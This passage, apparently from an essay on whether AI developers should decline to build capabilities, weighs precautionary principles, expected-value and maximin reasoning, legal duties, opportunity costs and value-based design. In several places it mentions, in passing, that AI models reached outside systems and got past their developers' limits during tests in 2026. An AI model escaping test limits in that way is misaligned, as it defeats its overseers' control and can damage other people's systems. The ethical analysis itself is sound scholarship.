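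Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise conflicts with the replaceability argument, under which the company should carry on because its rivals would still be building and it would still think itself the most careful of them. If he means it, Anthropic accepts that it should not build some things even if someone else will.

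## The precautionary principle

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't specify how much evidence that would take. A company that waits for proof of danger may not get it until after a disaster. The precautionary principle is that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. It comes from environmental policy, where regulators had repeatedly waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had proved that asbestos causes lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

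### Weak and strong wordings

The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out only one reason for inaction, so a government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much still complies.

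In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version of the principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network publishes, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and does not require the precautions to be cost-effective. Whoever proposes an activity must prove that it is safe. The people it might affect must have a part in the decision, which must consider all the alternatives, "including no action". An AI company would therefore have to consider not building the system.

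Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure they then take must be proportional to the level of protection they want and consistent with what they have done in similar cases. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new evidence comes in. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. Officials may also just fund research, or do nothing. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk a political responsibility, so it isn't for scientists to make.

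### Filling in a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that these versions of the precautionary principle all have three parts: a damage condition (what harm people fear), a knowledge condition (how much evidence of it they need) and a remedy (what they should do about it). People can't apply the principle until they have specified all three.

Take an AI system that can break into computer networks without human help. A precautionary rule for it might be:

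- **Damage:** an attack could shut down hospitals or power stations across a country.
- **Knowledge:** the system has broken into a well-protected test network, although nobody knows whether it could do the same to a real one.
- **Remedy:** the developer keeps the model's weights private and gives access only to security teams it has vetted.

Small changes to the rule's wording make a large difference. If the knowledge condition were only that nobody can rule out such an attack, and the remedy were a ban on training the system, the rule would prohibit much AI research. If the condition were that the system has already shut down a hospital, the rule would no longer be precautionary.

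How much evidence to require also depends on the decision. Before training, there is no system to test, and the only evidence is the behaviour of earlier models and the forecasts of people who study them. A rule about development therefore has to take effect on weaker evidence than a rule about deployment, or it will never apply in time.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether a product can be sold when evidence about its safety is missing. In the European Union, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's policy. But producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them, so an untested drug stays off the market while most other untested products can go on sale. The Commission allowed officials to require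 the same of other producers case by case, but refused to make this a general rule.

A reversed burden of proof requires only that the developer meet some stated standard, as drug companies do. It does not require proof that a technology is completely safe, which critics sometimes object is impossible. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a company may deliberately avoid studying a product that counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. If the company needs the evidence to get approval, it has a reason to pay for the research.

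The 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe puts the burden of proof on developers. This burden is harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug company may collect evidence by giving an unapproved drug to volunteers, starting with a few people and small doses. An AI developer also has to build a system before testing it, but the critics want to prevent it from being built. Testing can itself be risky, since the AI models that reached outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. Requiring developers to show that a system is safe therefore suits deployment well. Before development, they would have to argue from smaller models and the security of their laboratories, which is weaker evidence than tests of the system itself.

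### Where precaution departs from expected value

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a system (the figures are invented, in arbitrary units of value). If things go well, the system does 100 units of good. If they go badly, it does 50,000 units of harm. Not building it is worth 0. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the expected value of building is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−50,000) = 99 − 500 = −401.

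A company that maximizes expected value will not build the capability. Neither will one that follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because the worst outcome of building is −50,000 and the worst outcome of not building is 0.

If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, the expected value of building becomes

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−50,000) = 99.9 − 50 = +49.9.

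Expected value now favours building. The worst outcome is as bad as before, so a company that follows maximin still refuses.

| Chance of disaster | Expected value of building | Choice by expected value | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −401 | Don't build | Don't build |
| 0.1% | +49.9 | Build | Don't build |
| 0.01% | +94.99 | Build | Don't build |

The two methods start to disagree when the chance of disaster falls below about 0.2 per cent, or one in 501. Above that, ordinary risk-benefit reasoning is enough to stop the project without a special principle. Below it, a company that refuses gives up a good bet to avoid the worst outcome. Maximin also takes no account of the size of the benefit. A company that followed it would refuse even if success were worth a million units and the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

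These sums require a known probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) adds an intermediate case, in which people know only a range. If experts can put the chance of disaster between 1 and 5 per cent, the expected value of building is negative throughout that range, so the company doesn't need the exact figure. If they can say only that it is between 0.05 and 2 per cent, the range includes the break-even point, and the company can't use expected value to decide. A precautionary principle is most useful in cases like this.

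### Jonas and the worse forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral reason for caution in such cases. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. A person may gamble with their own life, but Jonas thought nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, whatever the prize. He also proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. A company following this rule, whose experts put the chance of disaster between 0.05 and 2 per cent, would act as though it were 2 per cent. The expected value of building would then be −902, so the company would not build.

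The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people who regularly discount good news will end up with false beliefs, and that this may do more harm than good. Defenders of the principle answer that regulators and scientists have different aims. Scientists take great care not to announce an effect that doesn't exist, even if that means missing some real ones. Regulators who demanded the same standard of proof for danger would approve some harmful products, so regulators may reasonably accept more false alarms.

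That answer works for a regulator who acts on a pessimistic forecast without necessarily believing it, but it does not show which forecasts deserve attention. Anyone can produce a worse forecast than the last one, and if the worst forecast always prevails, the most alarmed person makes the decision. Jonas's rule is also meant for threats to humanity as a whole, so it has little bearing on voice cloning.

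### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known critic of strong versions is the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) is that they give no guidance, rather than that they are too cautious. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a developer releases the AI system that breaks into networks, criminals may use it against hospitals. If the developer withholds it, criminals may find flaws in hospital software that the system could have found first. A rule against any step that might endanger health would therefore forbid both releasing and withholding the system.

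Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. They tend to think of nature as harmless, so they fear a new machine more than an old disease. They also respond to vivid dangers without asking how likely they are.

Weak versions such as Rio's avoid this problem, but Sunstein considers them trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* uses the term "dilemma objection" for the charge that the principle is either empty or self-defeating.

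History is evidence against the charge that weak versions are empty. In many documented cases, people used the lack of proof as an argument against regulating something that turned out to be harmful. Steel also examined supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that regulators had often done nothing, or something minor and easy to reverse, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. Even Rio's modest wording therefore rules out something that governments really do. However, the documented failures come largely from collections about warnings that came too late, so they don't show how often early warnings are right.

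### Two ways to repair the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases in which maximin is a sensible rule. Sunstein quotes the example he used. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is plainly the better choice. Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added the last one here:

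- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The requirement of realism rules out precautions against disasters that are merely imaginable. The philosopher Hopster notes that another writer calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement".

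Few situations meet all four conditions, so the restricted principle doesn't forbid every option. But those that do are easy to decide. As Steel objects, nobody needs a principle to recommend avoiding a catastrophe when little would be lost by doing so, and several rules that conflict elsewhere give the same answer in these cases. One of these rules is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. In the worked example, the company could regret a loss of 50,000 if it builds, but only a missed gain of 100 if it doesn't. Minimax regret therefore favours not building, as maximin does. If success were worth 60,000, minimax regret would favour building, while maximin would still favour not building. The company would then care about the gain, so Gardiner's conditions wouldn't help it choose between the rules.

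*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, makes a different criticism. It uses precautionary practices from navigation to argue that people's sense of when to be careful matches a variety of habits better than it matches any one rule.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains it, means preferring less costly precautions to more costly ones. To write a rule, regulators first decide how much safety they want, then set the knowledge condition as low as they can without making the rule inconsistent.

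Suppose regulators restrict any activity if there is a credible account of how it could kill thousands of people. Under this rule, they might ban training AI systems that break into networks. The ban fails the test of consistency if there is an equally credible account of thousands dying because hospitals never found the flaws in their software. Giving access only to vetted security teams is more likely to pass, since they could still find the flaws. If a ban and vetted access would both give enough safety, regulators should choose whichever costs less.

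Steel's method is a better reply to Sunstein than Gardiner's, because regulators can use it when precautions have real costs. Its weak point is the word "credible". People who want to build frontier AI can nearly always name a catastrophe that it might prevent, such as a pandemic. If regulators find that catastrophe as credible as the one AI might cause, they must either ask for more evidence of danger or choose a milder precaution. Both predictions about frontier AI are speculative, so Steel's method leaves much of the original disagreement unresolved.

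### Does frontier AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The American law professor Matthew Tokson thinks that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. His paper *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk of extinction from AI. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He also argues that people can estimate the risk from its parts: the chances that developers build AI more capable than humans, that it does not share human goals, and that it then wipes people out. Each part has precedents, such as the native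 species that invasive animals have driven to extinction.

Tokson's two arguments fit together awkwardly. If the 10 per cent figure is reliable, maximin is unnecessary, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh almost any benefit in an ordinary calculation. If the figure is a guess, maximin may apply, but the survey adds little to the case for it. The figure is probably closer to a guess. People can know how to train a model without knowing how often a more capable species destroys a less capable one, and multiplying three uncertain estimates gives a very uncertain result. Frontier AI therefore seems to meet the condition that people have no reliable probabilities, at least for the most extreme outcomes.

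It also meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, if extinction is among them. It is harder to say whether extinction is realistic. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI systems can get past their developers' limits and damage other people's computers, but much weaker evidence that a system could kill everyone. Still, Gardiner requires only a credible threat, and many of the people who build these systems consider this one credible.

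Frontier AI as a whole fails Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein points out that removing the worst outcomes of AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", and people waiting for a treatment care more than a little about such gains. A defender of Gardiner could answer that no gain matters beside extinction. But then any project with an unacceptable worst outcome would automatically meet the condition, and people would have to give up anything that might credibly end in catastrophe, however much good it did.

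Maximin also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable result. In the worked example, not building was worth 0, which is too hopeful for a company whose rivals keep building. Such a company's worst outcome is −50,000 whether or not it builds, so maximin gives it no reason to refuse. The rule supports a halt that binds every developer much more strongly than it supports one company stopping alone.

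Gardiner's conditions therefore don't justify refusing to build frontier AI altogether, but they may justify narrower refusals. Delaying every developer by a few months would give up far fewer of the gains. The worst outcome of an AI system that designs new pathogens is terrible, and researchers could probably get most of its benefits from safer tools.

Sunstein's later work is closer to Gardiner's view than his 2003 article might suggest. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but attractive under certain conditions. Four years later he warned that a society that paid to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left to spend on lesser dangers that were almost certain to happen. He nevertheless concluded, with AI as one of his examples, that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is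 possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting for more information would be unwise.

### The claimed duty to regulate AI

Some lawyers think that caution about AI is already a legal obligation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

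1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies to any threat to humanity's existence, and not only to environmental threats.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people's lives as well as not to take them.
4. Together, these rules oblige states to act against threats to life even when nobody knows how likely they are.
5. AI may be a threat of this kind, so states must regulate its development.

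Lawyers disagree about the principle's status in international law. The European Commission called it a "full-fledged and general principle of international law" in 2000. Two years later the American official John Graham said that the United States recognised no universal precautionary principle and considered it mythical, "like a unicorn". Sunstein, who quotes Graham, notes that versions of the principle appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ so much that they are weak evidence of a single binding rule.

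There is a good reason to extend the precautionary principle from environmental law to AI. Governments act before they have proof because some damage is irreversible, and extinction would be irreversible too. Lawmakers have also extended the principle before. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef because of mad cow disease, although scientists were still unsure how dangerous the disease was to people. But the court was applying the European Union's own treaty to a disease that scientists could study in cattle. Rio's Principle 15 begins with the words "in order to protect the environment", and the governments that agreed to it did not agree to apply it to AI.

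A larger difficulty is that most of these rules permit governments to act but do not require them to. In the beef case, the court held that European institutions "may take protective measures" before a risk is fully apparent. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety, a country may temporarily restrict imports when the evidence is insufficient, as long as it looks for more evidence and reviews the restriction. Rules like these protect a cautious government from complaints by its trading partners. Rio's wording is closer to a duty, but it covers only cost-effective measures, and states need only act "according to their capabilities".

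The duty would therefore have to come mainly from the right to life. Courts hold that states must sometimes protect people from danger. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), for example, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Extinction at an unknown date, caused by a system that nobody has built yet, is hard to describe as an immediate risk. Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to extend the duty to uncertain threats, but a principle that only permits action can't widen a limited duty. Their argument is more convincing as a proposal for changing the law than as an account of existing law.

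Even if courts accepted a duty to regulate AI, a government might comply without stopping anyone from building it, for example by requiring tests before release and a reliable way to shut systems down. Because the duty would fall on states, a company could go on building whatever its own government allowed.

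## The moral cost of not building

The duty to protect life, which Druzin and colleagues use to argue for restricting AI, can also be a reason to build it. If an AI system would find cancers that doctors miss, deciding not to build it leaves some patients undiagnosed. The opportunity cost of that decision, meaning the value of the best alternative given up, includes those patients' diagnoses.

The argument that refusing to build also harms people needs four premises:

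1. The capability would reach people who are ill, poor or in danger, and would make them better off.
2. They would not get the same help in another way, or would get it too late.
3. They have a moral claim on whoever decides.
4. Their claim outweighs the harms and wrongs that building would involve.

The first two premises are empirical and the third is moral. The fourth is both, because assessing it means estimating the harms and then weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

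### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening suggests that declining to build a capability is not always the safe choice. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every breast X-ray, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each X-ray for risk, and one radiologist read most X-rays while two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. False alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading.

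With a difference of that size, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers annually. If there were a year's delay, those women would find out later or not at all. But the trial did not measure deaths, and some cancers found by screening would never have made the patient ill. Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance.

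The first premise is therefore well supported for detection but unproven for survival. It was much weaker for earlier software. American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection for breast X-rays after regulators approved it in 1998, but Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that it had not made radiologists more accurate, so building it quickly would have helped nobody. The Swedish results also cover only one narrow tool, so a company can't use them to show that patients need a frontier model.

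### Who makes the argument

Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* gave an early general version of this argument after an online summit in 2004. More is a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The principle's full wording, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Proactionary principle*, requires anyone proposing a restriction to count the restriction's own costs and "those of opportunities foregone", and to judge risks by the available science instead of popular perception. More (2006) added that precaution denies poorer countries the chance to accept some environmental damage in return for growth, as rich countries once did.

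More's principle doesn't always favour building. In a fuller version of *The Proactionary Principle*, he ranked immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, which would put treating today's cancer patients ahead of preventing a speculative AI disaster. But he also ranked irreversible effects above temporary ones, which would count in favour of preventing extinction.

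Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) turned the idea into a default for regulators, who should let people experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He warned that basing policy on worst-case scenarios would prevent the best outcomes from ever happening. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argued that precautionary rules would slow AI development and make it more expensive, and that governments should deal with most problems as they arise.

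The investor Marc Andreessen made the strongest claim, writing in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the resulting preventable deaths are "a form of murder".

All of them had something to gain. More later ran Alcor, an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, so he had a personal interest in faster medical progress. Thierer worked for free-market research groups that depend on private donors, and large technology companies help fund Castro and McLaughlin's think tank. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. These interests don't make the argument false, but they are a good reason to check its first premise carefully, since an investor can profit from a medical product that doesn't help patients.

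### Failing to help and doing harm

When Andreessen writes of murder, he equates failing to save people with killing them. Many philosophers think doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Philippa Foot (1967) compared two doctors. One uses a scarce drug to save five patients who each need a small dose, leaving a sixth, who needs all of it, to die. The other kills a healthy person to make a medicine that saves five. In both cases one person dies and five live, but only the second doctor seems to have done wrong. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

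James Rachels (1975) replied with two cases in which the difference seems to disappear. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but as he walks in he sees the boy slip and hit his head, and he watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, although he only allowed the death.

But Jones wanted the boy dead and could certainly have saved him without giving anything up. A company that turns down a medical project doesn't know whether the project would work, would have to pay for it, and doesn't want anyone to die. If that company were guilty of murder, every company that makes video games instead of medicines would be guilty too.

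Banning a tool is different from failing to build it. An official who grabs the arm of someone throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer does more than fail to help. A government that forbids hospitals to use a working screening tool is like that official, and Andreessen is right that it owes the patients a justification. It may have one if using the tool would harm other people. In a later paper, Foot argued that a driver hurrying to rescue five people may not run over someone lying in the road. Exposing people to a small risk is different, since otherwise nobody would be allowed to drive an ambulance, but the objection to doing so grows stronger as the risk grows and as fewer of the people exposed to it stand to benefit.

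The distinction between doing and allowing harm usually counts against building something dangerous. A developer who builds the system does the harm it causes, while one who doesn't build it only allows the illness it might have cured. People who judge by consequences alone will reject this distinction and compare how much harm would follow from each choice.

### The reversal test

Because people are used to things as they are, they may also undervalue what they lose by not building. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this status quo bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad is asked whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If so, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best, and if they can't, they are probably biased.

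Suppose a hospital board refuses to introduce AI in breast screening. If the hospital already used it, would the board go back to two radiologists for every X-ray and find fewer cancers? If not, it needs to explain its refusal. It might have a good answer, because withdrawing a tool may not undo the effects of introducing it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors detected growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before they started using it, and in 22 per cent of those done without it afterwards. A board could reasonably worry about becoming dependent on the tool.

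The test is awkward for people who oppose both slowing down and speeding up AI development. The present pace results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it because it was best for patients or for safety. The test is no problem for Andreessen, who wants to go faster, or for campaigners who want a pause, but it can't show which of them is right.

### How long is it worth waiting?

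Suppose that delaying a system by a year costs benefits worth 1 unit, and that a catastrophe would cost 200. Delay pays if

(cut in the chance of catastrophe) × 200 > 1,

which means a cut of more than 0.005, or half a percentage point. If the chance is 5 per cent, a year's work has to remove a tenth of it. If the chance is only 0.4 per cent, even removing it entirely would not justify the year.

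The same calculation shows when the developer should launch. Suppose the risk starts at 5 per cent and each year of safety work removes a fifth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk to 4 per cent, which saves 2 units and loses 1. The fourth year cuts it by 0.51 percentage points, which saves just over the 1 unit lost. A fifth year would cut it by 0.41 points and save only about 0.8 units, so the developer should launch after four years, with a risk of about 2 per cent remaining.

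The invented figure of 200 matters most here, and it depends partly on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will otherwise die.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could keep their chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

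(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while the technology becomes safer. In the model, about 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk from safety work outweighs the deaths that an immediate launch would have prevented. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming that safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year.

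| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| As above, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| As above, and each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The recommended launches are still dangerous. By the paper's formula, launching after the 9.4-year wait carries about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety work achieves nothing, launching at once is the best choice in the basic model even at a risk of 95 per cent.

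In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to build quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This makes sense only if the system is safe to keep and test in a laboratory. There is some reason to doubt that, because AI models reached outside systems during tests in 2026.

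The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to secret military projects or becoming permanent. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

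The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that the paper leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. The omission makes a very large difference, because Bostrom had argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Haggstrom also thinks most people would refuse a sizeable risk of everyone's death for a thousand-year life, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

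Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised further objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One was that the model measures only the length and quality of people's lives, although people also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Another was that it leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. A third was that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, which is the second premise of the argument from opportunity cost. Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of ethics at a time and would not endorse this one all things considered. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

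The objection about future people is the most damaging, because the result depends so heavily on leaving them out. People who accept leaving them out still face a problem. Bostrom notes that the risk could instead stand for the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. The simplest model would then count the deaths of 97 per cent of people as an improvement if the rest could live for 1,400 years, and anyone who believes in rights will reject that.

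But the paper also supports delay in some cases. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the recommended delay in every row of the table is more than six years, even though the model excludes everyone not yet born. That is much longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down.

Nobody knows how much a year of research improves safety, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the consequences. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the final 18 months of development, at full speed, carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under one policy, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then repeats the original development path while its growing supply of chips leaves more computing power for safety. This cuts the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.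 The policy depends on productive safety research, and if research were much weaker, no policy could keep the monthly risk under the chosen limit and also finish within a year of the original date. The figures come from one group's guesses, and Gan doesn't put a price on a catastrophe, so the model can estimate what customers would lose but not whether the lower risk justifies that loss.

### What lay people say about not developing AI

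In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to choose a task that AI might change drastically. Medical uses were the most common choice. Participants described and rated the harms and benefits of developing AI for that task, then did the same for not developing it. When finally asked whether developers should go ahead, 83 per cent said yes.

The strongest predictor of whether participants said an AI use should be developed was how bad they thought it would be to go without it (standardised coefficient 0.27). The perceived benefits of going without it came next (−0.20), followed by the perceived benefits of developing it (0.16). The perceived harms of developing it had no clear effect on the yes-or-no answer. These participants, at least, treated the harm of going without a use as a reason to build it.

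The costs they described were mostly modest. About 13 per cent mentioned wasted time or resources and 6 per cent mentioned physical harm, while 17 per cent saw no harm at all in going without the use. Many saw advantages in going without it, such as depending less on technology (26 per cent), learning skills (21 per cent) and keeping jobs (18 per cent). Opposition was highest for uses at work, where 28 per cent said developers should not go ahead.

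The study can't show that thinking about lost benefits changed anyone's mind. People who already liked a use may have rated its absence worse. The questions about not developing it also came just before the final question, which could have given those answers more influence on the final answer. The participants were English-speaking Americans recruited online, and about 86 per cent had said at the start that technology of this kind should exist.

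## Judging a capability by the values it serves

A value-based approach judges a technology by the human values it serves or damages, as well as by its risk of harm. It makes room for objections that have little to do with safety, since someone can think a system is safe and useful and still want a person to do the job. Many of the advantages that people in the *Particip-AI* study saw in going without an AI use were of this kind, such as learning a skill oneself.

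Suppose a company offers a program that writes condolence letters. The letters are tactful, the program keeps no data, and nobody is injured or cheated, so a risk assessor would have little to report. Someone using a value-based approach would also ask what the program is for, such as comforting the bereaved or sparing the sender an awkward half-hour, and whose idea of a good letter the developers built into it. They would also ask what happens to the practice of writing condolence letters once everyone knows that most of them took a few seconds. Part of the comfort is that somebody took trouble, so a widow may get less from many polished letters written by the program than from a few clumsy ones that people wrote themselves.

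Ordinary risk assessment can count the widow's loss as a harm, but only if someone notices it, and people looking for injuries and fraud probably won't. A value-based approach also lets people question the project's purpose, which they take as given when they only add up harms and benefits.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, began developing value sensitive design with colleagues in the 1990s. In "Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems" (2006), Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning defined a value broadly, as something a person or group considers important in life. They described three kinds of investigation, which a design team repeats as it learns more:

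- **Conceptual:** the team works out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. It considers indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects although they never use it, as well as users.
- **Empirical:** the team uses interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what these people value and how they behave.
- **Technical:** the team examines which features of the technology help or hinder those values, and designs the system accordingly.

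In one study by Friedman and colleagues, a camera on top of a building sent live pictures of the plaza below to a large screen that served as a kind of window in an office. They surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza. Most thought they should have some privacy even in a public place, and more women than men had concerns about the camera. A team that asked only the office workers could easily have missed this.

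Suppose a company wants to build a companion chatbot for lonely old people. The chatbot would call them every evening, talk in a warm voice and remember earlier conversations, and the company would charge a monthly fee.

In the conceptual investigation, the team would list the old people as users, and their children, friends and carers as indirect stakeholders. It would also ask who would pay. If the likely buyers are children who want to feel less guilty about not visiting, the product mainly serves their peace of mind and not their parents' wish for company. The team could stop the project at that point, before writing any code.

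The empirical investigation would start from mixed evidence. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who spent the most time with a chatbot were lonelier and saw less of other people. Participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The company could investigate some of this without building anything, by having its staff play the chatbot on the telephone. If the old people then rang their families less often, that would be a reason to stop.

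In the technical investigation, the team would look at features such as memory. A chatbot with a memory can ask an old man about his sore knee, but the company then also holds a record of what he said about his daughter's divorce. Storing the record only on his phone might solve that. A harder problem arises if users feel better only while they believe the chatbot cares about them. No design could then give them both comfort and honesty, and the team would have to give up one or abandon the project.

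The team can therefore find reasons not to build in any of the three investigations, but the method has no step that requires them to decide whether to build. The method is for designers, who usually join a project after someone else has approved it.

### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten started at an earlier stage, with researchers and their funders. In "Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation" (2013), they argued that governments had concentrated on the risks of products and neglected questions about purpose, such as why researchers want to do the work, who will benefit and what the alternatives are. The table applies the four parts of their framework to the companion chatbot.

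| Part | What it involves | Question about the chatbot | Finding that would favour not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Asking "what if" about possible effects | What if councils cut home visits because the chatbot is cheaper? | Old people would probably see fewer visitors |
| Reflexivity | Examining one's own motives and assumptions | Do we want long calls because they help, or because they keep subscribers? | The business fails unless users become dependent |
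| Inclusion | Consulting the public and the people affected, early on | What do old people and carers think, including those who would refuse it? | Most would rather spend the money on something else |
| Responsiveness | Changing course because of what people have learned | Who can alter or cancel the project? | No change to the design would deal with the problems |

Anticipation should also cover what happens if the company closes. The communication researcher Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users grieved as if a person had died.

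Responsiveness can lead to an actual decision not to build. Stilgoe and colleagues described an example from a British project on solar geoengineering. The engineers wanted to pump water up a hose to a tethered balloon a kilometre high and spray it into the air, as practice for spreading reflective particles. The public research council funding the project would release the money for the test only after a panel had reviewed it against five criteria. The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation, since the balloon would release only water, but it wanted more work on explaining the project's purpose, thinking through its eventual uses and finding out what the public thought. The council postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application, and continued its other research.

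A review of physical risk alone would probably have let the test go ahead, so the wider questions made a difference. But Macnaghten chaired the panel, so the paper is an insider's assessment of the process. The council could also withhold funding, whereas a company that pays for its own chatbot doesn't need a funder's approval.

### When the right result is no technology

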